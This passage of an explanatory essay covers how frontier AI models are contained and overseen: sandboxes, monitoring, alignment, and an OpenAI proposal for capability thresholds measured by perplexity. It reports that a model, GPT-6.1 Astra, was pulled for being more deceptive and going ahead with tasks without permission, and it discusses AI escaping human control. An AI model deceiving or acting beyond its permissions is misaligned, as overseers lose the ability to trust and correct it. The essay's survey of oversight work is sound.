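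The isolation cannot last, because people eventually want to use the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company relies heavily on sandboxes and monitoring during training, then increasingly on the model's alignment and on controls in the surrounding system as the model gains wider access. Alignment means that the model behaves as its developers intend. Like a built-in kill-switch, it is part of the program, so it is copied with the weights, along with any faults it has.

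OpenAI treated faults in GPT-6.1 Astra's behaviour as a reason to cancel its release. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI still hoped to train later models from the same base.

By December OpenAI was proposing limits on models' abilities. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders want developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate before a model passes each of a series of thresholds. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand. For the first threshold, the main question would be whether people can still monitor the model, which OpenAI finds harder as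 models improve.

Setting a threshold requires a way to measure what is being limited. Ray could measure how much of Tierra's memory was occupied, but there is no equally simple measure of a model's ability. OpenAI suggests starting with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that different laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published, and the proposal does not settle who would enforce the limits.
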